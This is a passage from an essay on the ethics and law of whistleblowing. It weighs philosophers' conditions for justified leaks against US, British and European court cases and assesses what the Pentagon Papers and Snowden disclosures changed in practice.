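The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Leaks*, doubts that leakers can decide for themselves whether a leak is justified. He describes whistleblowing as a kind of moral risk-taking, in which the whistleblower bets that her fellow citizens, once they know about a secret operation, will say they should have been told and would have rejected it. Only they can judge whether she was right, and they can do so only after the disclosure.

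Walzer argues that a potential whistleblower should expose an operation that is clearly illegal or monstrously immoral, just as anyone who can stop a massacre should stop it. In less extreme cases, she needs good reason to think that the mission doesn't require secrecy, and her disclosure mustn't endanger personnel in the field. He contrasts the date of the D-Day landings, which the Allies had to hide from the Germans, with recent American operations in places like Niger, where the enemy knew about the fighting but American voters didn't.

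In Walzer's view, a sincere conscience isn't enough to justify breaking secrecy. It may entitle someone to refuse military service, but not to make a decision that affects large numbers of other people. Officials at least have advisers, and colleagues who watch them, while a whistleblower is usually alone. The public also can't tell whether she is what Walzer calls a "good worrier."

This describes well how reputations form, but it is hard to use as advice, because a person deciding what to do now can't consult a consensus that may take thirty years to appear. Public approval also doesn't make a leak right. Walzer partly admits this when he says that a detached and fully informed observer could probably judge a particular disclosure objectively, though he argues that politics has no such observers.

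Sagar (2015) argues in *Against Moral Absolutism* that a secrecy pledge does not forbid every leak, because congressional committees and courts rely on the executive for their information and may miss unlawful activity. But he thinks employees may not leak just because a policy offends them, since they volunteered for the job and can resign, and since other people will share the danger if the leak makes the country less safe.

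Sagar therefore requires the following:

- The leak must expose an abuse of public authority, which he understands as a violation of law.
- The leaker must have clear and convincing evidence of the abuse.
- The leak must not put a disproportionate burden on national security.
- The leaker must use the least drastic means, and make public only what citizens and overseers need.

He derives all of these requirements from the single idea that leakers act on behalf of citizens who never authorised them, and so have a weak mandate and should do as little as possible with it. Sagar's earlier book adds a fifth requirement, that leakers disclose openly, but he waives it when the wrongdoing is gross.

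Sagar reluctantly allows leaks because he has so little faith in the alternatives. Aftergood (2014), in a review of Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks*, thinks he gives up on the alternatives too quickly. Between 1996 and 2012, the government's own classification appeals panel completely overturned agencies' decisions in 27 per cent of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41 per cent, even though Sagar expects such officials to have no interest in openness. The panel would have been little help to Snowden, though, because it has no power to stop a surveillance programme.

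Bellaby starts from the generally held view that people should protect others from serious harm when they can do so without much sacrifice. Intelligence agencies have a further obligation, because their powers are justified only by the need to protect the political community. When an agency itself causes unjustified harm, Bellaby thinks it loses its claim to its employees' silence, and an insider who knows about the harm may act on the community's behalf. The insider must still weigh the harm of the programme against the harm of exposing it, and choose an audience suited to the problem. If a few officers misuse a surveillance tool, their colleague should report it internally, but the public may be the right audience if the whole programme is the problem.

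Bellaby also argues that whether employees *must* speak depends on how bad the harm is, how senior they are, and what they would suffer for speaking. In each of two surveys he cites, 69 per cent of whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or been forced to retire, and in one of them 84 per cent also reported anxiety or depression. Consequences like these can turn a duty to speak into a mere right, but not when the harm is extreme.

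Bellaby's example is the CIA's torture of detainees after the September 2001 attacks. According to the Senate report he relies on, interrogators told headquarters that prisoners were cooperating, and headquarters ordered them to carry on. Bellaby thinks the interrogators should have spoken out, but he blames their managers more, because the managers knew more, had more power and ran the programme. This is a plausible judgement about blame, but it isn't much of a safeguard, because the people with the strongest duty to expose the programme were the ones who wanted it.

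Ceva and Bocchiola distinguish two views of whistleblowing, which helps explain why these writers don't address each other's arguments. The first, which they call "extrema ratio", or last resort, treats whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience, allowed only when normal procedures have failed. The second, "deontic" view treats it as an ordinary duty, because members of an organisation answer to one another for how they use their positions, and reporting wrongdoing is part of that. Ceva and Bocchiola think we need both views.

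Delmas's act condition belongs to the last-resort view. Bellaby's duty to speak looks more like the deontic view, although he grounds it in harm. The deontic view strongly supports reporting a problem to colleagues, overseers or anyone else whose job is to fix it. It is harder to see how it could justify giving documents to a newspaper, unless the people inside are no longer accountable for what they do, and that exception relies on the last-resort view.

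### Ellsberg, Manning and Snowden judged

Ellsberg's disclosure is easy to justify. The Pentagon Papers showed officials misleading the public about a war, which voters plainly ought to know about. Delmas says Ellsberg exposed war crimes, but his defenders don't need to claim that much. He spent more than a year trying to get senators to release the papers, and he withheld the diplomatic volumes. He also had at least one other person to argue with, his former colleague Anthony Russo, who helped copy the papers. Delmas wrongly describes Russo as the *New York Times* journalist who published them. Walzer thinks most Americans have slowly come to believe that Ellsberg did the right thing.

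It is less clear that Ellsberg would pass Sagar's test. Misleading the public about a war is disgraceful, but it isn't necessarily illegal. If an abuse of authority has to break the law, Ellsberg may not have exposed one. Because his leak is so widely admired, that seems to me a reason to doubt the test.

Hmm.

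## What the courts decided and left undecided

An American jury that tries a leaker decides whether the accused deliberately gave defence information to someone who had no right to it, not whether the leak met Delmas's conditions or Sagar's. It may have to convict a person whom every juror admires. The Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, the case against Ellsberg collapsed, and Manning went to prison. No judge in any of these cases ruled on whether the leaker was right, though people cite the outcomes as if courts had judged the leaks themselves.

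### What prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors usually charge leakers under section 793 of Title 18 of the US Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, which is part of the Espionage Act. One subsection covers people who held the material lawfully, as Ellsberg did, and another covers people who had no authority to hold it. In either case, prosecutors must prove roughly the following:

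1. The accused had a document or other information relating to the national defence.
2. The accused gave it to someone not entitled to receive it, or kept it when obliged to hand it over.
3. The accused did so wilfully.
4. If the charge concerns information rather than a document (something said over the phone, for instance), the accused had reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or to help any foreign nation.

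The ten-year maximum applies to each offence, so someone who leaks several documents can face decades in prison. The section also punishes people who conspire to leak, or who receive defence documents knowing they were obtained illegally.

The Supreme Court held in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) that "national defence" covers far more than weapons and troop movements. Judges have generally also required that the government kept the information closely held. "Wilfully" means roughly that the accused knew the disclosure was unlawful. An analyst who has signed a secrecy agreement and then copies pages stamped Top Secret will have trouble denying knowing this.

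None of this requires prosecutors to show that the leak did damage or that the accused wanted it to. The phrase "reason to believe" concerns what the accused could foresee, not her motive. An official who leaks proof of torture in order to stop it can probably foresee that a hostile government will use the story as propaganda, and reason to believe that the leak could help a foreign nation is enough.

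Judges therefore tend to keep motive out of the trial. Ellsberg later recalled that when his lawyer asked him why he had copied the papers, the prosecutor objected and the judge wouldn't let him answer. Before Manning's court-martial, the military judge ruled that her reasons were mostly irrelevant to guilt, though she could raise them at sentencing. Motive mattered indirectly to the most serious charge against her, aiding the enemy, because prosecutors had to show that she knew the enemy would receive the material. The judge acquitted her of that charge, which could have brought a life sentence.

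In 1985 a jury convicted Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, under the Espionage Act for giving satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to *Jane's Defence Weekly*. He argued that Congress had meant the Act only for spies, and that the First Amendment protected disclosures to the press. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 1988. Its ruling binds the federal trial courts in Virginia and Maryland, where the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA have their headquarters. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and has never decided whether the First Amendment protects people who leak such information to the press.

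In *What We Owe Whistleblowers* (2021), Jameel Jaffer of the Knight First Amendment Institute counts Morison as the only person convicted under the Espionage Act in the twentieth century for giving secrets to the press. The Obama administration later indicted eight people for such leaks, and the first Trump administration indicted five more. Prosecutors had become much more willing to use the statute, though it had barely changed.

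### The Pentagon Papers cases

In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing any more of the study. The Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three. Its unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. The ruling did not vindicate Ellsberg, although people mistake it for a vindication more often than any other. He was not a party to the case, and nobody asked the Court to decide whether he had committed a crime.

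The ruling left open whether the newspapers could be prosecuted for publishing. All nine justices wrote separate opinions. Justices White and Stewart, whose two votes the majority needed, thought the government might be able to prosecute after publication even when it could not justify blocking publication beforehand. The government left this possibility largely untested for decades. It eventually charged Assange under the Espionage Act, but he pleaded guilty in 2024 to a single conspiracy count, so no appeals court had to decide how far the Act applies to publishers.

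Alexander Bickel, who had argued the newspaper's side, later called the result a "disorderly situation" (quoted in McCraw and Gikow 2013). The government may try to keep its secrets and may punish employees who reveal them, but it can seldom stop the press from printing what gets out. Bickel thought that ending the disorder would mean sacrificing either the government's privacy or public debate. Jaffer points out that the source may go to prison for a story that wins the reporter a Pulitzer Prize.

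In the Pentagon Papers case, the administration still prosecuted Ellsberg and Russo, as the Library of Congress notes. A grand jury first indicted Ellsberg two days before the Supreme Court ruled. A fuller indictment in December 1971 charged both men under three subsections of section 793. They faced eight charges of espionage, six of theft and one of conspiracy, according to TIME's *Pentagon Papers: Case Dismissed*.

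Government misconduct ended their trial in Los Angeles. Men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, looking for material to discredit Ellsberg. The judge, Matthew Byrne, disclosed that Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman had offered him the directorship of the FBI during the trial. Then, as POV recounts, it emerged that the FBI had illegally recorded conversations between Ellsberg and Morton Halperin, who had supervised the Pentagon study. The government said it couldn't find the records.

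On 11 May 1973 Byrne declared a mistrial and dismissed the charges. He said the case raised serious factual and legal issues that he would have liked a jury to decide, but that the government's conduct had made a fair decision impossible. According to TIME, defence lawyers suspected that the administration had deliberately withheld the wiretap records so that the case would be dismissed before Byrne could uncover anything else.

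Ellsberg therefore went free without a verdict. Nobody ruled on whether giving a secret history to a newspaper was espionage, or whether photocopying papers and putting them back was theft. An ABA Journal anniversary note uses the word "acquitted" in its headline, but its text correctly says that the judge dismissed the charges. The dismissal was a response to government misconduct, including the burglary by Nixon's operatives, and doesn't show whether a jury would have doubted Ellsberg's guilt.

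### Six prosecutions and their outcomes

In 2017, Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed *The Intercept* a single classified report about Russian cyberattacks on the American election system. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave the same outlet documents about drone strikes.

| Person | Charges | Outcome | Time served | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg | Espionage Act, theft, conspiracy (1971) | Mistrial and dismissal, 1973 | None | Died in 2023 with no conviction |
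| Drake | Ten counts, five under the Espionage Act (2010) | Plea to one computer misdemeanour, 2011; a year's probation and 240 hours of community service | None | Conviction stands; no known pardon |
| Manning | Espionage Act, aiding the enemy and others (2010–11) | Court-martial, 2013; 35 years | About seven years | Sentence commuted in 2017; no known pardon |
| Winner | One Espionage Act count (2017) | Guilty plea, 2018; 63 months | About four years | Released in 2021; no known pardon |
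| Hale | Espionage Act and theft (2019) | Guilty plea to one count, 2021; 45 months | About three years | Released in 2024; no known pardon |
| Snowden | Disclosing defence information and communications intelligence; theft (2013) | No trial | None | Russian citizen living in Russia; no known pardon |

The last column could already be out of date. President Trump signed 63 pardons and commutations on 3 December 2026, and his administration had not published the full list by the next morning, according to AP's *President Trump signs more pardons and commutations* (2026).

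Only Manning's case reached a verdict after a contested trial, a court-martial decided by a military judge alone. The other convictions came from pleas. A defendant who faces several ten-year counts and can't tell the jury why she disclosed the information has a strong incentive to accept a plea deal, which leaves the legal questions undecided.

The espionage charges against Drake were for keeping secret documents at home, not for giving them to anyone. Days before his trial was due to start, prosecutors withdrew some of their evidence because they didn't want to reveal the technology it described. They then dropped all ten counts in exchange for the misdemeanour plea. The judge sharply criticised them for how long they had left Drake under suspicion. Drake avoided prison, but he lost his career in intelligence and his legal costs were enormous.

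The sentences follow no obvious scale. Winner leaked one report and received a longer sentence than Hale, who leaked many documents. Benkler (2014) notes in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* that Manning's 35-year sentence was far longer than any earlier one for a leak to the press. President Obama gave this disparity as a reason for cutting her sentence to about seven years, and also pointed out that she had stood trial and taken responsibility. He did not say that she had been right to leak, and his commutation, unlike a pardon, only shortened her punishment.

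Snowden has not been pardoned. The White House rejected a pardon petition with more than 167,000 signatures in 2015, according to CNN's *Edward Snowden Fast Facts*. A year later Eric Holder, who had been attorney general when prosecutors charged Snowden, said that he had performed a public service by starting a debate but must still be penalized. When Snowden became a Russian citizen in 2022, the State Department repeated that he should return to the United States and face justice, the Butler Eagle reported. After Trump's election victory in 2024, there were new calls for a pardon. Sue Gordon, a senior intelligence official in Trump's first term, objected that Snowden had harmed America and its allies, according to Stars and Stripes (2024).

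The Intercept (2017) reports that Snowden has offered to return for a fair trial, but says an Espionage Act trial wouldn't be fair because he couldn't argue that the public had benefited. He is right about the law, but he might still lose if he could make that argument, since a jury would also hear about the military files he copied.

One American court has ruled against Snowden, in a civil case. In 2019 the Justice Department sued him for publishing his memoir without first submitting it to the CIA and the NSA, as his secrecy agreements required. He lost, and in 2020 he agreed to forfeit more than $5 million in earnings from the book and speeches while keeping his right to appeal. This contract dispute is a better guide than any of the criminal cases to what an AI company could do to a former employee who discloses its information.

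### Benkler's proposed defence

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, wants Congress to give leakers the argument that Snowden can't make. He models it on the necessity defence, under which someone may break a law to prevent a greater harm. His version of a public-interest defence would require three things:

- a reasonable belief that the disclosure exposes a substantial violation of law, or substantial systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance
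- steps to avoid causing imminent, specific and substantial harm that outweighs the benefit of disclosure
- communication through a channel likely to bring the information to the public

The defence would cover any charge over the leak, including theft, and would protect journalists as well as their sources. Courts would presume that a leaker had acted reasonably if the material concerned certain grave matters, such as serious human-rights violations, surveillance practices, or life-threatening decisions in war and public health. A court could forgive more carelessness about harm the more important the revelation was.

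Benkler argues that intelligence agencies suffer from groupthink and self-deception like other big bureaucracies, but their secrecy stops outsiders from correcting them. He compares leakers to an electric fuse that blows when the system is overloaded. Nobody can predict which employee's conscience will lead them to leak, which is partly why the threat keeps the agency honest. He also examined 22 cases since the Second World War and concluded that the defence he proposes would mostly have led to the same outcomes, though he admits those outcomes were haphazard.

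Benkler's defence closely resembles Delmas's theory. His first element corresponds to her subject condition and his second to her harm condition, but none of his elements requires the leaker to try lawful channels first. He also doesn't require the exposed conduct to be illegal, so Ellsberg, who might fail Sagar's test, would have a strong defence. Snowden would have a strong defence for disclosing the phone-records programme, but a much weaker one for disclosing files about military capabilities.

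Critics worry that such a defence would encourage too many leaks, since every employee would second-guess every classification decision. Jaffer, who supports a defence of this general kind, replies that a leaker who misjudged would face the same prison sentence as today, and that even one who judged correctly would risk an unsympathetic jury and ruinous legal bills. He adds that allowing people to plead self-defence hasn't eroded respect for the law against killing. These are decent answers about the typical employee, but leakers aren't typical, and someone who is certain she is right won't be much deterred by the chance that a jury will disagree.

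The difficulty of holding the trial seems more serious. To show that a leak did more harm than good, prosecutors would have to explain the harm, which could mean revealing an informer or a method that the leak had only hinted at. A federal statute lets judges replace secret evidence with summaries, but Drake's prosecutors still gave up evidence to protect a secret. Under Benkler's scheme, the government might have to drop its cases against the leakers who had exposed the most sensitive information. Jaffer responds that courts can judge the public value of a disclosure better than the executive can, and that the executive is a poor judge of leaks about its own misconduct. That's true, but prosecutors would still need a way to present the secret evidence in court without exposing it.

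The term "systemic error" is also a problem. Nearly every failed policy involves some systemic error, and the people who ran the policy will usually deny it. A jury might end up deciding whether a war was a mistake. Benkler would probably answer that "substantial" limits which errors count and that juries already apply vague standards such as reasonableness. Sagar's narrower requirement, a violation of law, would be easier to apply.

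Jaffer makes an argument for a public-interest defence that should appeal to prosecutors. At present, a careless leaker can claim to be a persecuted whistleblower because courts never consider whether the leak did any good. If the defence were available, a conviction would mean that the leaker had made that case and failed to persuade. Such a defence is unlikely to be adopted soon. *The Public Interest Defense*, a Northwestern law journal article that compares Benkler's proposal with a balancing test devised by Heidi Kitrosser, calls genuine reform a longshot because the government has little interest in giving up power to dissenters.

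### British leakers

Britain briefly had something like a public-interest defence, but lost it after a jury acquitted a leaker. In 1984 Clive Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, sent a member of Parliament documents showing that ministers had misled Parliament about the sinking of the Argentine warship *General Belgrano* during the Falklands War. Ponting relied on a provision of the Official Secrets Act of 1911 that allowed an official to pass information to someone if it was his duty "in the interest of the State" to do so. The judge told the jury that the interest of the state meant the policy of the government of the day, which left Ponting with practically no defence, but the jury still acquitted him.

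The jurors gave no reasons for acquitting Ponting, and their verdict set no legal precedent. It showed only that twelve people wouldn't convict him for this leak. Parliament responded with the Official Secrets Act 1989, which dropped the words Ponting had relied on. Under the new Act, prosecutors don't have to prove that a disclosure by a member of the intelligence services did damage.

David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday* in 1997. When he was prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act 1989, he wanted to argue that he had acted in the public interest. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Act allows no such defence and that this doesn't violate freedom of expression. The judges reasoned that Shayler could have taken his concerns to a range of officials, or asked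 for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. He was later sentenced to six months in prison.

That reasoning turns Delmas's act condition into a complete bar. She would excuse a leaker who skipped official channels because they were useless, but the Lords assumed the channels would work. The ruling makes much more sense for an officer who has found a corrupt colleague than for one who objects to a policy approved by the officials who would hear the complaint.

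Katharine Gun's case might have made the courts reconsider this. Prosecutors charged her under the 1989 Act, and she planned to plead necessity, arguing that she had leaked to save lives by preventing an unlawful war. Her lawyers asked for the government's legal advice on the invasion of Iraq. When she came to court in February 2004, the prosecution offered no evidence, saying only that it no longer had a realistic prospect of conviction. Her supporters have always suspected that the government wanted to protect the legal advice. Whatever the reason, the judges never had to decide whether a necessity defence could succeed.

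### The European balancing test

The European Court of Human Rights does weigh the public benefit of a leak. It hears complaints that European states, including Britain, have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its leading case is *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, the press officer of Moldova's chief prosecutor, gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians were leaning on prosecutors to protect police officers accused of mistreating detainees. He lost his job. The court ruled that his dismissal violated his freedom of expression, after considering six factors:

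- whether he had another effective way to report the problem
- how much public interest the information had
- whether it was authentic
- how much damage the disclosure did
- whether he acted in good faith
- how severe the penalty was

This list includes most of what American judges exclude. Guja's letters weren't classified, but the court later applied the same test in *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013) and ruled for an intelligence officer who had exposed illegal phone-tapping. Under this test, the court weighs national-security secrecy but doesn't treat it as decisive.

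*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) applied the test to a private company's documents. Raphaël Halet, who worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. They helped show how such companies used the country to reduce their taxes. The tax arrangements were legal, and a colleague, Antoine Deltour, had already leaked a much larger collection. The Luxembourg courts fined Halet €1,000 because they thought his documents added too little to the debate to justify the harm to his employer.

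A panel of the European court agreed with Luxembourg in 2021, but the court's Grand Chamber later reversed that decision by twelve votes to five. The Grand Chamber accepted that the leak had harmed the firm, its clients and the public interest in professional secrecy, but thought the information mattered more. It held that a leak can still be valuable after a debate has begun, since people may need several disclosures to understand a complicated practice. It also accepted that the public can have a legitimate interest in conduct that breaks no law. The public's interest is strongest for illegal acts, weaker for acts that are legal but reprehensible, and weakest for matters that only provoke a serious debate about whether the public is being harmed.

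Of these rulings, *Halet* comes closest to the AI employee's situation. Halet owed a duty of secrecy to a private firm, the people he exposed were not elected officials, and his employer could plausibly say that everything was lawful. A safety researcher in London or Paris who leaked evidence of a dangerous but legal product could base an argument on the ruling, but one in San Francisco could at most cite it as a non-binding foreign opinion. The tax returns Halet leaked were also embarrassing rather than dangerous, so the court didn't have to consider documents from which a reader might learn how to do harm.

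### What a verdict can show

An American leaker's conviction would show that she disclosed defence information and knew she wasn't allowed to. On Delmas's theory, this would be good evidence that she had breached her duty to respect how a democracy allocates power. But it would be almost no evidence of whether the need to inform the public outweighed that duty, because the judge would have stopped the jury from considering that question.

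Clemency is an even worse guide to a leak's merit. Morison, who leaked the photographs of the Soviet carrier, worked part-time for the publisher of *Jane's* and hoped for a permanent job there, which makes his leak hard to admire. He served eight months of a two-year sentence, and President Clinton gave him a full pardon in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Hardly anybody believes that his leak was better than Manning's or Snowden's, as it would have to be if pardons tracked merit.

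Some of Snowden's critics object mainly to his refusal to stand trial. John Kerry, then secretary of state, said in 2014 that Snowden should "man up" and make his case in an American court. This criticism draws on the tradition of civil disobedience, in which people break the law on principle to change a law or policy, and traditionally act openly and accept the punishment. Pozen (2019), in *Edward Snowden, National Security Whistleblowing and Civil Disobedience*, explains that accepting punishment is supposed to show humility towards one's fellow citizens. He replies that Snowden did identify himself, that exile is also a serious penalty, and that part of the trial would be closed to the public. Kerry's demand would be fairer if the court would let Snowden make the case Kerry asked him to make. Pozen also thinks that deciding whether Snowden counts as a civil disobedient wouldn't settle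 whether he was justified. Whether he stands trial wouldn't settle it either. Ellsberg's surrender and Snowden's flight didn't change what the public learned from the documents.

A judgment like *Halet* is better evidence of whether a disclosure was right, because the judges looked at the benefit, the harm and the alternatives. But they were deciding whether Luxembourg could punish Halet, not whether he should have copied the tax returns. The law protects plenty of foolish or unkind speech, and it could protect a foolish leak too. The judges who considered Halet's 16 documents also disagreed at almost every stage, even though they had all the facts and years to think.

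## What the leaks changed and what harm they did

Historians can consider whether a leak did any good, which most American juries cannot. But leaks happen amid other events, so it is easy to credit one with a change that would have happened anyway. For each supposed effect, it helps to ask what changed, whether it would have changed without the leak, and whether the change lasted. The same questions apply to supposed harms, but much of the evidence about them is secret.

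### The Pentagon Papers and the Vietnam War

Ellsberg wanted to end the Vietnam War, but the war continued after the leak. President Nixon had been withdrawing American troops since 1969 and continued to do so after the *New York Times* published its first article in June 1971. He also bombed North Vietnam heavily in 1972 and won re-election in a landslide that November. The peace agreement came in January 1973, 19 months after the article.

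Public opinion hardly moved after the Pentagon Papers were published, probably because it had already turned against the war. In a Gallup poll in May 1971, the month before publication, 61 per cent of Americans said that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, and 60 per cent said so in January 1973. The papers may have made opponents of the war angrier or more confident, which this question wouldn't measure, but they don't seem to have created many new opponents.

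Nine days after the first article, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to call for withdrawal within nine months if North Vietnam released its prisoners. Senators had been pushing similar proposals for a year, so the leak may not have caused the vote. The House then removed the deadline.

Delmas counts lost public trust among the possible harms of leaking. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, 54 per cent of respondents in 1970 said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. In 1972, after the Pentagon Papers, 53 per cent said so, and by 1974 only 36 per cent did. Most of that fall came during Watergate, so people seem to have reacted more to Nixon's conduct than to Ellsberg's leak.

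Damage to national security is also hard to find. Erwin Griswold, the government lawyer who told the Supreme Court that publication would be gravely dangerous, wrote in the *Washington Post* in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat from it. This is unusually good evidence because he had argued the other side. But Ellsberg had kept the four diplomatic volumes from the newspapers, so Griswold's admission is weak evidence of what would have happened if Ellsberg had released everything.

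### From the leak to Watergate

The leak had a much bigger effect on Nixon than on the war, even though the papers stopped in 1968 and mostly embarrassed his predecessors. He worried that his own secrets would be next, and he wanted to discredit Ellsberg. Events then went roughly as follows:

1. In July 1971 the White House set up a secret unit to stop leaks, nicknamed the Plumbers. Its staff included Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer, and Gordon Liddy, a former FBI agent.
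2. In September, Hunt and Liddy organised the burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, Lewis Fielding. The burglars found nothing useful.
3. Liddy moved to Nixon's re-election campaign, where he and Hunt planned to bug the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. In June 1972 police arrested five men there, two of whom had also broken into Fielding's office.
4. Hunt wanted money. In March 1973 the White House lawyer John Dean warned Nixon that Hunt was threatening to talk about his earlier work for the White House, and they discussed how to pay him.
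5. Nixon resigned in August 1974. The House Judiciary Committee had by then approved an article of impeachment that accused him, among other things, of keeping a secret unit that tried to prejudice an accused man's right to a fair trial. The accused man was Ellsberg.

Egil Krogh, who went to prison for his part in the Fielding burglary, wrote in 2007 that this earlier crime was the real cause of Nixon's fall. But before the Pentagon Papers leaked, the administration had already begun tapping the phones of officials and reporters in 1969, and in 1970 Nixon had approved a domestic spying plan that included burglaries, then withdrawn it. His campaign might well have spied on the Democrats even without the leak. The leak probably explains why these particular men did the spying and why the White House was so anxious to keep them quiet.

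In 1973 Congress cut off money for further American combat in Indochina, and Ellsberg later argued that Watergate had left Nixon too weak to resume the bombing. If so, the leak helped end the war, but very indirectly. This isn't much use to anyone deciding whether to leak, because it depended on the president's staff committing a burglary nobody could have predicted.

### The end of bulk phone records

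Snowden has a much better claim to have changed something directly. Under the phone-records programme, companies gave the NSA records of nearly every call in the country, showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. An analyst could search for a number once one of 22 designated officials found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each person had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach a million people.

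The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) provides the best evidence of what the telephone records programme achieved. The board, an independent agency within the executive branch, had access to classified files and briefings. It could not identify "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

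By three votes to two, the board also concluded that Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government relied on, didn't authorise the programme. The programme Snowden exposed was therefore probably unlawful as well as ineffective, but the board found no evidence that officials had acted in bad faith or used the records to harass anyone.

In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, agreed that Section 215 didn't authorise the collection. The court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional and declined to order an immediate halt. Section 215 expired on 1 June, a few weeks after the ruling, as the ACLU recounts. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The government could still obtain records connected with a particular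 suspicious number if a judge approved.

This might not have happened without Snowden. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, had approved the NSA's phone-records programme in 2006 and renewed the approval about every 90 days. Congress had extended Section 215 as recently as 2011. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another NSA programme because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the agency was spying on them. The ACLU avoided that problem because it was a Verizon customer and Snowden had leaked the secret court's order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. It sued six days after the *Guardian* published the order.

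An earlier, vaguer leak had achieved much less. In 2006 *USA Today* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA was building a database of Americans' phone calls. Some of the phone companies denied taking part, the paper later said it couldn't confirm that two of them were involved, and the collection continued for years. Jaffer, of the Knight First Amendment Institute, claims that none of the surveillance reforms after 2013 could have happened without Snowden. Nobody can prove this, but it is hard to see how he could be wrong about the phone records.

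Bulk collection did not return, but the programme that replaced it performed poorly. The government collected more than 151 million call and text records under the new programme in 2016 and more than 534 million in 2017, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which called this the opposite of what the reformers intended. That is a bit harsh, because the old programme had collected records of nearly every call in the country. But the new one wasn't much more useful. Only two of the 15 intelligence reports based on it gave the FBI unique information, and only one of those led to an investigation, according to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the programme cost over $100 million in three years. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 after repeatedly collecting records it shouldn't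 have. The programme's legal authority expired in March 2020, except for investigations of earlier events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*.

### The one suspect

The phone records had arguably helped to find one suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in southern California. A jury convicted him and three other men of sending, or conspiring to send, $10,900 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. After Snowden's leak, officials used Moalin's case as their main example of the records' usefulness. The FBI's deputy director told Congress that the bureau had closed an earlier investigation and couldn't have reopened it without a tip from the NSA.

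Three appeals judges then read the classified file. In *United States v. Moalin* (Berzon, 2020), they concluded that the programme had violated the surveillance statute and might have violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. They upheld the convictions because the phone records hadn't tainted the evidence at trial. They added that any contrary impression created by officials' public statements was inconsistent with the classified record.

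This ruling complicates Sagar's requirement that a leak expose a violation of law. Snowden's disclosure of the phone-records programme now meets that requirement, but when he made it, the only judges who had considered the programme had approved it. The public rulings that it was unlawful came from lawsuits and appeals that relied on his disclosure, so a leaker who waited for a court to declare the programme illegal might never have got such a ruling.

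### Section 702 and the spread of encryption

PRISM, the other programme in Snowden's first revelations, fared much better. It operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their conversations with Americans, without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008, after a leak to the *New York Times* revealed that President Bush was allowing wiretaps without warrants, and the law authorised much of what the leak had exposed.

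The oversight board that condemned the phone-records programme decided later in 2014 that the core of Section 702 was lawful and valuable. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and again in 2024, the second time until April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The programme grew after Snowden's leaks. The government estimated that it had about 89,000 targets in 2013. By 2025 it had 349,823, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

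Congress tightened the rules with 56 changes in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), though supporters and critics disagree about how much difference they made. The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Snowden probably deserves only indirect credit for this. The immediate cause was a series of embarrassing court findings about improper FBI searches, but his leak had led to the USA FREEDOM Act, which pushed the government to publish the secret court's important rulings.

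Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Congress had extended it by ten days in April and then by another 45, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but the House voted down a further extension on 11 June, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Surveillance continues under existing court authorisations, which remain valid until they run out on 17 March 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

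*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. The lapse is therefore hard to count as a belated victory for Snowden. It also may not last. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hoped to revive the law through the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived. In mid-November, negotiators had still not settled whether the bill would include it.

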